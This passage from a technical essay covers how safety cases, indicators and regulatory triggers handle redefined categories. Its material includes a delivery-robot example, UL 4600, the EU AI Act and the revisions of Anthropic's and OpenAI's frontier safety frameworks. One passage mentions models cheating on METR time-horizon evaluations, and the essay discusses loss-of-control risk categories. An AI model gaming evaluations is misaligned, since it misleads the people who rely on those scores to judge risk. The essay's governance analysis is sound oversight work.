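Even then, the Act will give companies little technical guidance. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, point out that it doesn't define fine-tuning or separate it from other modifications. Under the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Afdideh and colleagues cite an objection by Hacker and Holweg that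 this threshold may miss techniques that use little computation but have large effects, such as editing facts stored in a model. The same objection applies to redefining a concept, which needs no computation.

Afdideh and colleagues propose to describe each modification by its mechanism, goal, data requirements, duration and extent, and by the type of model. This record would help an assessor see what the engineers did. But it could be the same whether they retrained the model on the old labels or on redefined ones, so a company would also have to record the version of its labelling guide.

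### When a developer has to update a model report

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, those that could pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A developer that signs this chapter writes a model report, which explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

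The developer has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives these examples:

- one of the listed conditions has occurred;
- the model's capabilities or tendencies, or the tools and computing power available to it, have changed materially or are about to;
- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways;
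- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss;
- new developments cast doubt on the old evaluations, or better methods of evaluation have appeared, or the risk assessment turns out to be materially inaccurate for some other reason.

If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish the report before it releases the change. For its most capable models on the market, the developer must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities haven't changed since the last report.

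The general condition is unusually broad because it refers to the justification rather than the software. A developer might have to update its report after rescoring old evaluations, even if the model hasn't changed. For example, if a report relied on METR's lowest time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol and the developer later decided that cheating should count as success, the justification would be in doubt.

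Somebody still has to notice the redefinition and judge that its effect is material. A developer could make this more reliable by stating that the justification fails if the definition of any capability in the report changes. The developer could then check for such a change by comparing two documents.

### UL 4600 and its indicators

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products, first issued in April 2020 for cars and other light vehicles. It requires the company to have a safety case and to keep checking it against operational data, using safety performance indicators (SPIs). According to a presentation on the standard by Fratrik and Nneji (2020), SPIs should show whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data look as expected.

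A safety performance indicator (SPI) ties a metric and its threshold to a claim. Denney and Pai add an exposure, the amount of operation over which to measure the metric. An SPI can combine results from a whole fleet over weeks, whereas a runtime monitor has to stop one robot in time.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, work out what the standard requires of a company when a safety performance indicator is breached. A breach means that the claim is false, not just that it needs a closer look. The company must then find the cause and respond. It may lower the vehicles' speed, restrict where they go or, in extreme cases, ground the fleet. It may also have to correct the software or the training data, and revise the safety case and the indicators themselves. How quickly it must act depends on the fleet's size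 and how far the risk has risen.

The standard doesn't allow a company to rely only on lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened. A calculation based on Denney and Pai's taxiing aircraft shows why. They turn a safety target of one runway overrun per million taxi operations into an indicator that allows at most one overrun in a million operations. If overruns are independent, an aircraft that exactly met the target would still breach the indicator by chance about 26 per cent of the time, and an aircraft with three times the target overrun rate would pass about 20 per cent of the time. Leading indicators count events that happen earlier and more often than accidents, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe.

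Leading indicators also have problems. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that a claim can be false while its SPI stays within the threshold, that a large safety case has too many claims to give each one an indicator, and that a warning may come too late to act on. They also raise the possibility that no set of indicators is enough in an open and changing world.

### An indicator for the robot

Assumption A2, that no pedestrian approaches faster than 2 m/s, suits an SPI because the robot already tracks the people it detects. Let $n$ be the number of people it labelled "pedestrian" and tracked for at least a second, and let $n_{\text{fast}}$ be the number of these who averaged more than 2 m/s over some full second. The indicator is

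$$I = \frac{n_{\text{fast}}}{n}.$$

The indicator should count movement in any direction, because a rider who overtakes the robot may later come towards it. It can register a fast "pedestrian" even when nobody is in danger.

The threshold should be above zero because sensors make errors, even though a single person moving towards the robot at 2.5 m/s makes A2 false. If each position may be wrong by 25 cm, a speed averaged over one second may be wrong by 0.5 m/s, so a person walking at 1.6 m/s may be recorded at 2.1 m/s. Suppose that trials with people walking at known speeds produce one such false reading per 1,000 tracks. The company would then expect 10 false readings in 10,000 tracks. If it allows up to 20, or 0.2 per cent, false readings alone would exceed the limit only about once in 600 periods of that length.

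If 5 per cent of the "pedestrians" are riders, the fleet will record more than 20 fast tracks after meeting about 400 people. The 50 robots meet 5,000 people in a ten-hour day, so this takes less than an hour. The company would learn that A2 is false without needing a collision or a detector class for riders.

The indicator is less useful when scooter riders are rare. If one pedestrian in 1,000 rides a scooter, the company should expect ten riders and ten false readings in 10,000 tracks. The indicator would then breach less than half the time, even though A2 was false throughout. Having somebody watch the video of every fast track would improve the indicator at low cost.

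After a breach, the company could limit all its robots to 1.2 m/s, the speed already worked out for riders, and then has to check the recordings. If the recordings show joggers at 3 m/s, the robot always had enough distance to stop, because at its normal speed it can stop for anyone approaching at up to 4 m/s. The engineers can rerun the proof with a higher limit on approach speed and lift the restriction. If the recordings show riders, the engineers have a reason to split the class, and they need new tests and a new theorem before the robots can speed up.

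Splitting the class also makes the indicator misleading. Once riders have their own label, the share of "pedestrians" above 2 m/s falls from about 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, so the pavement looks safer although the same people are using it. An unannounced redefinition could be worse. If annotators stop labelling riders and the engineers retrain the detector, it may treat riders as background, and the indicator would then improve because the robot no longer detects them.

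According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires a company to consider whether to update its SPIs when it analyses the safety of a software update, and to record which version of the system each measurement came from. The delivery company should also record the version of the labelling guide, and start a new series of measurements when the guide changes. It should investigate a sudden fall in the indicator as seriously as a rise. It could also add a companion indicator that label changes would not affect, using a sensor that doesn't classify anything to measure the share of all moving objects on the pavement that exceed 2 m/s.

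Ratiu and colleagues also propose meta-SPIs, which are indicators about the other indicators. One detects losses that happen while no SPI for the lower-level claims is in breach. If a rider crashed into the robot while every lower-level indicator was within its threshold, the company would have evidence that its whole set of indicators was inadequate.

### How the four regimes compare

| Regime | What counts as a change | Who decides | Would a redefinition with the same software trigger a review? |
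|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, with a PCCP | A modification that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change of intended use, unless it follows the plan | The manufacturer at first; the FDA approves the plan and any new submission | Only if it changes the intended use; using the new definition to test a later update would also depart from the plan |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | The provider at first, then an assessment body where the Act requires one | Arguably, if the documents that state the intended purpose contain the definition |
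| EU Code of Practice | Anything that materially undermines the justification in the model report | The developer, which sends updates to the AI Office | Yes, if the developer notices it and considers the effect material |
| UL 4600 | A software update, or a breach of an SPI | The company's safety engineers | Only if it shows up in an indicator, and it may make the indicator look better |

In each case the company makes the first judgement, and it can't count on an outsider to notice a changed definition. It can solve most of this problem by adding its own trigger, which treats any edit to a definition that a safety claim depends on as a change to the system. Comparing two versions of a labelling guide takes minutes. Annotators' habits can also change without an edit, so the company needs a regular check as well, perhaps every three months, in which annotators relabel a fixed set of old recordings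 and somebody compares the results with the earlier labels.

### Whether to approve changes in advance

The best argument for pre-authorised changes is that a company will make fewer improvements if each one needs a new approval. If the delivery company had to wait six months for permission to add a class for riders, its robots would treat riders as walkers for those six months. Under a plan, the company also has to choose its pass mark before it sees the results, which makes it harder to explain away a bad score. And a reviewer who sees the planned changes together can consider their combined effect, which is easy to miss when they arrive one at a time.

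But a plan can include only changes its authors foresaw, and engineers often revise categories because of something they didn't foresee. The reviewer also has to approve a system that doesn't exist yet, and the manufacturer then judges whether it has kept to the plan, which outsiders may find hard to check. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of past and current FDA submissions that found the submissions persistently lacked the technical detail needed to evaluate a model's reliability and how it had changed.

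Companies also have an incentive to avoid triggering a review. If adding a class requires a new approval and rewording the labelling guide doesn't, a company in a hurry will be tempted to squeeze riders into an existing class by rewording the guide. Pre-authorisation could reduce this temptation by making it as quick to add the class, but only if the pre-authorised plan includes changes to the classes themselves.

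Splits seem the best candidates for advance approval, because the engineers can recombine the new classes and compare the result with the old one. A plan for the robot might allow the company to split "pedestrian" if more than 1 per cent of pedestrians turned out to move faster than 2 m/s. The conditions could be that independent annotators relabel the old recordings, the new detector finds all of 3,000 riders at 8 m and misses no more people overall than the originally approved one, and the robots keep to 1.2 m/s in the meantime. If the recordings showed electric bicycles travelling at 8 m/s, around which even a robot speed of 1.2 m/s is too fast, the plan would no longer apply and the company would have to go back to the reviewer.

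## Versioning the safety case and releasing the update

Once a reviewer has approved the split, the company has to make sure its robots run what the reviewer approved. A software version number isn't enough, because the approval covers only one combination of detector, labelling guide, safety argument and test reports, and these change at different times, often in different departments.

### The safety case as a configuration

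Engineers who maintain complicated machines keep a record, called a configuration, of which version of each part is installed and how the parts fit together at a given date. Kelly and McDermid apply the idea to safety cases, where the configuration is all the requirements, argument, evidence and context in force at a given time, together with the relations between them. In GSN, every goal, strategy, solution, context element, assumption and justification is an item in the configuration, and every arrow is a relation.

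Version control should cover the arrows as well as the boxes. If somebody moves C1, the definition of "pedestrian", from the top goal to G2, the definition no longer applies to the other branches. The text of every box stays the same, so comparing only the boxes would not reveal the change.

Kelly and McDermid also warn that their method is limited by how closely the diagram matches the documents behind it, and suggest labelling each goal with the relevant section of the safety case. C1 should likewise refer to version 3 of the labelling guide, rather than just "the labelling guide".

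### What a baseline has to pin together

A baseline is a fixed, identified set of versions that somebody approved together. The robot's baseline needs at least six parts:

- the system build, including the detector, the tracker, the planner and any code that translates one set of labels into another;
- the ontology, including the class list, the labelling guide and the scoring rules;
- the argument, with all its links;
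- the evidence, including the recordings and labels behind each report;
- the operating limits, such as top speed, delivery area and weather;
- the monitors, with their thresholds and the fallback controller.

Suppose the company approves these parts separately. The software group approves a new detector because it passed its tests. The data team approves a new edition of the guide, which narrows "pedestrian" to people on foot. The safety board approved the argument a year ago, and nobody has withdrawn that approval. Anyone who checks before the release will find every part approved, so the company releases the new model under the old argument. C1 still points to "the labelling guide", which now means the new edition, so the argument no longer covers riders even though nobody has edited it.

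Two versions of each of the six parts make 64 possible combinations, and the company has reviewed only two of them. Some of the others are dangerous even though each part works well in its own baseline. For example, the old gap monitor is set for people approaching at no more than 2 m/s. The new one allows 6 m/s, because the new baseline limits the robot to 1.2 m/s. If the new monitor is installed on a robot that still drives at 2 m/s, it raises an alarm only when the gap shrinks by more than 0.8 m in a tenth of a second. A rider approaching at 6 m/s shrinks the gap by exactly 0.8 m in that time, so there is no alarm, and the robot hits a rider it could have stopped for with the old monitor. Putting the old monitor on the slower robot is only a nuisance, because the robot then makes an emergency stop for nearly every rider who comes towards it.

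*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about undoing a release. A model may depend on particular feature definitions and data transformations, so engineers have to restore those along with the model. They can do this only if they have recorded everything that each deployed configuration depends on.

The robots can enforce the baseline themselves. The company computes a fingerprint from the list of versions, and a robot won't start a delivery if its software, limits and monitors don't match an approved list. Each robot also needs a permanent identifier, so that engineers can follow it from baseline to baseline. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), on trial releases for robots, shows that a fingerprint that includes provisional versions can't also serve as this identifier, because it changes with every trial and every promotion.

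### Tools for recording versions

OWL, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard language for ontologies, has long had annotations that let an author number a version, name its predecessor, and declare it compatible or incompatible with an earlier one. A declaration of compatibility means that the old terms keep their intended meanings, which a safety engineer needs to know. But the declaration is only the author's opinion, and reasoning software doesn't check it, so an author who had forgotten about scooters could declare two versions compatible in good faith.

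These annotations are part of an established standard. *Guidelines for a Dynamic Ontology* (Pittet, Cruz and Nicolle, 2012) proposed a more detailed history, stored inside the ontology. Each version links to the one before it and lists the author, the date and the operations that produced it. Changes to categories are kept separate from changes to individual things. In the paper's example, an ontology of wines, one version adds the class "straw wine" and the next adds a particular straw wine. With a history like this, the robot's safety team could find the new class "rider" without searching through thousands of relabelled recordings.

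The argument itself can be written in the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a machine-readable format for safety cases and similar arguments published by the Object Management Group (OMG), a standards body. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) describes the format, which keeps argument, evidence and terminology in separate packages. A term in a claim can link to an outside file, such as a hazard log, and include a query that finds the right entry. If "pedestrian" in goal G3 were such a term, a program could list every claim that used it. SACM can also mark a claim as assumed, in need of support or defeated.

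However, SACM has a standard version field only for items of evidence, not for terms or claims. Luke Emmet of Adelard, a safety consultancy, objected that parts of SACM's first version overlapped with configuration management and belonged in configuration management standards. In its response, filed under *Page73 ,section 13.2, figure21* (2011), OMG kept the version field for evidence and left users to attach their own tags to everything else. The company would therefore have to decide how to record which edition of the guide defines "pedestrian", and another firm's software might not read its tag.

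OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.3, from October 2023, as the formal standard and a beta of version 2.4 from September 2026. It is less clear how many companies use the metamodel. In 2019 Wei and colleagues wrote that graphical notations such as GSN were still the most popular approach, and Cârlan and colleagues found that industry still updated its safety cases by hand.

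In their research, Lee and colleagues propose a safety case pattern for continually changing systems. Its top claim is that a system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The support for this claim is a formal procedure for controlling changes, a comparison with the previous version, safety performance indicators within limits set in advance, and a record that somebody revalidated and approved the updated safety case.

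The comparison is the weakest of these, because it requires only that the new version show no statistically significant degradation. Suppose the old detector finds all 150 riders in the recordings and the new one misses five. A standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.06, so missing one rider in thirty isn't a significant loss at the usual 5 per cent level. A test with fewer riders would be even easier to pass. It would be better to state the largest acceptable loss in advance and require evidence that the real loss is smaller. Lee and colleagues use this kind of test, called a non-inferiority test, in another of their patterns.

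The paper also proposes three tools that are separate from the pattern. A Builder would help developers assemble a safety case and update it after each round of tests. Government bodies or accredited outsiders would use a Validator to check that the case is complete and consistent and that its evidence is authentic. A Registry would store the approved versions so that oversight bodies could trace changes. The paper's case study, an AI system that helps assess bids for government contracts, uses a different pattern, so it doesn't show how well this one works.

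### A protocol for the whole update

The protocol below is a synthesis, not a standard. Impact analysis and staged release are established practice, but there is less agreement on how to combine them for systems that learn. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for autonomous systems for the UK's defence laboratory, list the lack of industry consensus as one obstacle to changing these systems after deployment.

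| Step | Begin when | Finish when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose and classify the change | Somebody wants to change a definition, or an incident, indicator or relabelling check casts doubt on one | The old and new definitions are side by side, an engineer has named the kind of change, and temporary limits cover any claim already known to be false |
| 2. Trace the impact | The new definitions are fixed | Every flagged element has a judgement, and every "no impact" has a written reason |
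| 3. Re-stratify the evidence | The team has a list of affected claims | Each claim has enough results in the new categories, or the team has narrowed it |
| 4. Re-establish proofs and assumptions | The safety engineers have approved the new theorem's statement | The proof passes its checks, and each assumption has evidence and, where possible, a monitor |
| 5. Check the review triggers | The team has compared the whole change with the last approved baseline | The company has every outside approval it needs and has recorded why it needs no others |
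| 6. Approve the baseline | Steps 2 to 5 are complete for the same set of versions | One approval covers all six parts |
| 7. Run old and new categories in parallel | The new software can run without controlling the robots | It has met enough people, and annotators have checked the disagreements and a random sample |
| 8. Release in stages | Engineers have rehearsed the rollback, and a named person has authority to stop the release | Every stage has run for its planned time without meeting a stop condition |
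| 9. Keep a rollback | The first robot receives the update | The company decides in writing to retire the old version |

If any step fails, the team goes back to an earlier one. For example, if the robot can't detect riders at the distance the theorem assumes, they have to lower the speed limit and trace the effects of that change too.

The approval in step 6 permits a trial, not a full release. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction. An update starts as a frozen candidate. After an audit, it goes into a limited trial, called a canary release, and becomes permanent only if it passes criteria set beforehand. If engineers adjust the software during the trial, the result counts as a new candidate. Without this rule, an unaudited version could reach the whole fleet.

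A full pass through the protocol could take months. Kelly and McDermid mention that a team can batch changes and repair the argument later, and combining several small edits into one baseline would reduce the number of reviews. But it would also make a fault harder to trace to its cause, and a safety problem must be addressed before the next batch. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that leaving a system as it is can be riskier than updating it, so step 1 requires temporary limits.

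### The robot's change record

A change record collects the results of the steps in one place. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes an "evolution package" that contains the model changes, the monitor logs, the incident reports and the goals that need new support. The package also marks whether each of those goals needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review. When the ontology changes, the record should begin with the definitions.

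The delivery company's record starts when its speed indicator breaches and the video shows scooters. The company immediately limits its robots to 1.2 m/s. This changes the operating limits, so it creates a new baseline, version 1.1, with the old detector and the old monitor. The record for version 2 might then look like this, with invented figures:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Definitions | Guide 4 splits "pedestrian" into "walker" and "rider". It also widens the class, because guide 3 covered only upright people and guide 4 includes riders on scooters with seats. Somebody pushing a scooter is a walker |
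| 2. Impact | Reopened: A1, A2, G1 to G4, Sn1, Sn2 and the evidence about cars at crossings. Cleared: battery fires, because the battery and its use stay the same. Added: a goal for missed riders and a hazard entry for a rider who swerves and falls |
| 3. Evidence | Walkers: 2,850 old encounters and 150 new ones. Riders: 3,000 new encounters at 8 m, some with seated riders. The new detector missed nobody |
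| 4. Proof | A robot moving at up to 1.2 m/s stops before contact with anyone it detects at 8 m who approaches at up to 6 m/s. It needs 7.56 m. A survey of scooter speeds supports the new limit in A2 |
| 5. Triggers | The company's own trigger applies, because a definition changed. The reviewer confirmed that the plan approved in advance covers the change |
| 6. Baseline 2 | Detector 2, guide 4, argument 2 and its evidence; top speed 1.2 m/s, or 0.7 m/s on wet leaves and 0.5 m/s where somebody could first appear 5 m away; gap monitor set for 6 m/s |
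| 7. Parallel run | 12 days on all 50 robots, which met about 60,000 people, 3,000 of them riders |
| 8. Release | 2 robots for two weeks, then 10, then 50. Stop after any contact or any missed person. The shift manager can stop the release |
| 9. Rollback | Return to version 1.1. Keep old and new labels for 90 days after the full release |

The 150 extra walkers bring the 2,850 in the original recordings up to the 3,000 needed for a target of one miss in a thousand.

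The company can't go back to version 1, because that version's safety case assumes that nobody approaches faster than 2 m/s, which the company now knows is false. Version 1.1 is safer, but the evidence about riders is weak because testing of the old detector included only 150 of them. The company might accept this for a few weeks, but it should set a date by which it will either have better evidence or take the robots off the pavement.

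### Trying the new version beside the old one

During the parallel run, which engineers call shadow mode, the old software controls the robot while the new software processes the same camera images and records its answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places shadow mode after offline tests and simulations and before a canary release. It allows full deployment only after engineers have tested rollback and monitoring.

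Shadow mode works well for the detector but less well for the planner, because if the new planner had braked earlier, the rest of the recording would have been different. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) notes that a robot has a single set of motors, so two versions can't split traffic as they could on a website. It describes running the shadow version in a parallel simulator instead, where the result depends on how realistically the simulated riders behave.

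Annotators need to check the cases where the two detectors disagree. They also need to check a random sample of the video, and any moment when a proximity sensor registered something that neither detector reported, because both detectors may miss the same person.

The first stage of the release is a canary release on two robots, which together meet about ten riders a day. They would need 300 days to meet 3,000 riders, so the canary release can't establish that the detector meets its target, and that evidence has to exist beforehand. The canary release is for finding problems that the tests weren't designed to find, such as a tracker that loses people when their label changes. Because the new version now controls a machine that can hurt people, somebody with a stop button should probably walk beside the two robots at first.

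The company should also compare the canary robots with robots running the old version on similar streets at the same time. If it compares this week's canary robots with last week's fleet, a sunny weekend full of scooters could make the new version look worse. According to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), staged releases are standard in software engineering, but researchers have given little formal attention to using them for models while the world is changing.

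### A fleet that runs both versions

For several weeks, some robots run version 1.1 and others run version 2. If the robots warn each other about people around corners, a version 2 robot may send the message "rider" to a version 1.1 robot, which has no such category and may discard the message. The company can translate "rider" into "pedestrian" for version 1.1 robots. When a version 2 robot receives "pedestrian" from a version 1.1 robot, it can't tell whether the person is riding and should assume that they may be.

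The fleet's figures are also misleading if the company pools robots with and without the update. The split lowers the speed indicator from about 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent on each updated robot, so the fleet average is about 2.6 per cent when half the robots have the update and falls as more receive it. The company therefore has to calculate each indicator separately for each baseline.

A robot that has missed an update is more dangerous. Suppose one has been in the repair shop since before version 1.1 introduced the speed limit, and still has version 1. If the package for version 2 contains only what changed since version 1.1, installing it adds the new detector and the new monitor but leaves the top speed at 2 m/s. With that combination, the monitor ignores an approaching rider. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes a rule that would prevent this by allowing an update to be installed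 only if its signature is valid, its regression tests are on record, and the version it builds on matches the fleet's permitted upgrade path. The robot would then have to install version 1.1 first.

### A supplier that changes a model without notice

If the company buys its detector from a supplier who sends updates directly to the robots, the fingerprint check blocks any version that isn't in an approved baseline. The company also has to check what the supplier's safety claims cover. Wei and colleagues show how one safety case can cite a claim from another, using separate cases for the on-board and trackside parts of a European train control system. A cited claim is true only if the original is, so a supplier's claim about version 5 of the detector doesn't support a robot with version 6.

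A model that runs on the supplier's computers is harder to control, because the company can't take its fingerprint. Suppose the company uses a hosted language model to sort written incident reports into categories such as "near miss with a pedestrian" and "near miss with a vehicle". After an unannounced update, the model starts to count scooters as vehicles. The number of near misses with pedestrians falls, so an indicator based on it improves.

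*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the exact version of the model, prompt, tools and policy with every action. The company should do this and ask for a contract that guarantees a fixed version and notice before the supplier withdraws it. But a supplier could change the model without changing its name, so the company also needs a test. Each morning it could send the model the same 300 old reports and compare the answers with the stored ones. If an update changes one answer in a hundred, this test has a 95 per cent chance of showing at least one difference. A language model's answers often vary from one run to the next even without an update, so the company first has to measure how many answers normally change.

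When the model's answers change more than usual, the company should treat it as a new candidate. People can sort incoming reports until the model passes its tests. Somebody then has to re-sort every report received since the last good check before the change, which is possible only if the company kept each report's original text as well as its category.

### Rolling back after recording data in new categories

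Suppose version 2 has been running on all 50 robots for 20 days when a fault in the tracker forces the company to return to version 1.1. By then the robots have encountered about 100,000 people and logged each of them only as "walker" or "rider".

A program can change both new labels back to "pedestrian", but the result won't exactly match the old class, because guide 4 also added seated riders, whom guide 3 left out. If one rider in fifty was sitting, about 100 of the 5,000 riders in the logs were not pedestrians under the old definition, and the label doesn't show which ones. Calling them all pedestrians does no harm when a robot is deciding whether to brake, but it makes the new figures slightly different from the old series. A merge would lose more information, because a log that contains only "person" can't show how many of the people were children.

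The 90-day rule in the change record prevents this. To follow it, the company can record whether each rider was sitting. It can also leave the old detector running in shadow mode after the release to keep producing old labels, although annotators would still have to check them. Keeping the video also works, but someone would have to relabel it. Once the company stops using its chosen method, it can no longer roll back easily, so a named person should decide when to stop.

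*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* warns that rolling back a system doesn't reverse its external effects, and calls for procedures to compensate for them. If the company has already sent the city its near-miss figures in the new categories, it has to send a corrected set.

The safety case shouldn't revert fully to version 1.1 either. While working on version 2, the team added a hazard entry for a rider who swerves around the robot and falls. That hazard also exists for robots with the old detector, but version 1.1's hazard log doesn't include it. The company therefore needs a version 1.2, with the old detector and the new hazard log, and should approve it before the first robot receives version 2.

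## How AI developers revise the categories in their safety frameworks

Few outsiders would see the labelling guide where the delivery company defines "pedestrian", but the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models publish many of their definitions in documents they call safety frameworks. A framework lists the kinds of harm the company watches for, such as help with biological weapons, and sets capability thresholds for them, which the company tests for before it releases a model. These risk categories and thresholds form an ontology that release decisions depend on. Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised theirs since the start of 2025, and both already had findings about existing models under the old wording when they did so.

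### When "not reached" survives a new definition

Let $K_1$ be the set of all possible models that count as having reached a threshold under the old wording, and $K_2$ the set under the new wording. A finding that model $m$ has not reached the threshold means that $m \notin K_1$. It carries over to the new wording, whatever the model, exactly when

$$K_2 \subseteq K_1,$$

which means that the new threshold is at least as hard to reach. A finding of "reached" carries over when $K_1 \subseteq K_2$.

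Suppose a developer sets a threshold at the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. If it changes "a novice" to "anyone", more models meet the threshold, and it has to reassess every model it had cleared. If it instead adds "without any other expert help", fewer models meet the threshold, and the old clearances stand. When a revision broadens a definition in one respect and narrows it in another, earlier findings that a model did or did not meet the threshold don't carry over automatically.

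Many findings are less definite than "reached" or "not reached". OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated some models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A company should record whether it demonstrated an ability or only failed to rule it out. If it later narrows the definition, a demonstrated ability may also meet the new wording, but a failure to rule out the ability leaves open whether the model meets it. OpenAI also treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may get more out of the same model. A finding of "not reached" can therefore become outdated even when neither the model nor the definition has changed.

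### Anthropic's thresholds

*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the two main thresholds in version 2 of the policy, from October 2024. A model reached the AI research threshold if it could independently carry out complex research tasks that typically require human expertise. It reached the weapons threshold if it could meaningfully assist someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

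Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, a model could stay under the existing safeguards, the AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) Standard, if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That finding would still hold after a small change to a threshold if the model was far below both the old and new versions.

One revision that month widened the exclusions in the ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. A claim that the company protects a model to the ASL-3 standard could keep the same wording after this edit, but it covered fewer attackers, just as the robot's stopping claim covers fewer people if riders no longer count as pedestrians. Anthropic published the change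 in its version history and called it minor.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced much of the earlier scheme. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that the company made the change because its models had come close to some thresholds and, in biology, the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to stop training automatically if adequate safeguards weren't ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, argued that stopping while other companies continued could make the world less safe.

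In place of that commitment, version 3 requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned improvements and regular Risk Reports that set out the threats, evidence and safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, external reviewers will examine the reports. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

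This scheme has no direct equivalent of an old finding that a model was far from the thresholds. Thezvi reports that the ASL-3 protections should continue to apply across Anthropic's models, so the company no longer needs such a finding to decide whether to use them. But it now relies on the argument in a Risk Report to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This seems an honest response to tests that can't settle the question. However, risk could rise gradually without any single result setting off an alarm, which TuttoTech says worries some observers.

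Anthropic still uses thresholds but has since changed them. Its weapons thresholds are now called CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. If the definitions match the names, the thresholds no longer cover radiological or nuclear weapons. A model far from the old CBRN threshold would then also be far from CB-1, provided CB-1 requires at least as much help as the old threshold did. But a claim that a model can't help with a nuclear weapon would need a new place in the safety case.

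In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the models had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Version 3.4 of its safety policy took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, then listed updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. The June judgement carries over only if the new threshold for novel weapons is at least as hard to reach as the old one. More generally, Anthropic reassesses the risks in each report, which avoids errors in converting old findings to new thresholds. thezvi expects these reports every three to six months. Anyone comparing ratings across them still has to check which version of the policy each one used.

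### OpenAI's categories

OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. The new version has Tracked Categories, with capability thresholds called High and Critical, and Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but which don't yet have their own thresholds. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or beyond remedy. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It uses different categories, but OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

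| Before April 2025 | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological risks | Biological and chemical: tracked. Nuclear and radiological: research | One category for all four |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Cyber offence |
| Model Autonomy | AI Self-improvement: tracked. Long-range Autonomy, and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation: research | Loss of control |
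| Persuasion | Outside the framework | Harmful manipulation, with no tiers yet |

Splitting Model Autonomy raises the same problem as splitting "pedestrian". If any one of the three abilities had been enough for a High rating, a model rated below High would be below it on all three. But if the rating came from an overall judgement, a model rated below High could have been strong at AI research and weak at the other two. OpenAI gives reasons for the split, including that self-improvement needs different tests from the other two abilities, but no rule for translating old ratings. An engineer would have to check which tests produced each one.

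OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Earlier findings on persuasion then no longer supported any claim in this framework, though the change did not make them false. Thirteen months later, the related category of harmful manipulation appeared in the second framework, with a new definition and an approach that OpenAI calls exploratory. OpenAI also dropped the ratings "low" and "medium", which merged them into "not High". The old findings carry over because both ratings were below High. A company should still keep the separate ratings, because a rise from low to medium is an early warning that would be lost if both were recorded as "not High".

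Some of the definitions include a fixed date to prevent drift. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can help a novice create known threats meaningfully more than unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would. If the comparison were with "existing tools", the threshold would rise every time a better chatbot came out, and a model could fall below it just because its competitors had improved. A fixed date prevents this, but the comparison will become harder to test, because by 2030 few volunteers in a control group will be able to work as though they had never used a newer tool.

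OpenAI's framework has an explicit rule for carrying findings from one model to another. If a model had not reached High, versions OpenAI makes from it by distillation (training a model to imitate another), fine-tuning or quantization ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. This rule applies when the model changes but the definition of High stays the same. Like the limits on the robot's updates, it needs a fixed point of comparison.

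OpenAI has two frameworks in force at once and acknowledges that their definitions may differ. In the *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it includes a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Showing that a model poses no significant risk of severe harm under the first definition does not establish this under the second, so anyone making such a claim needs to specify which framework they are using.

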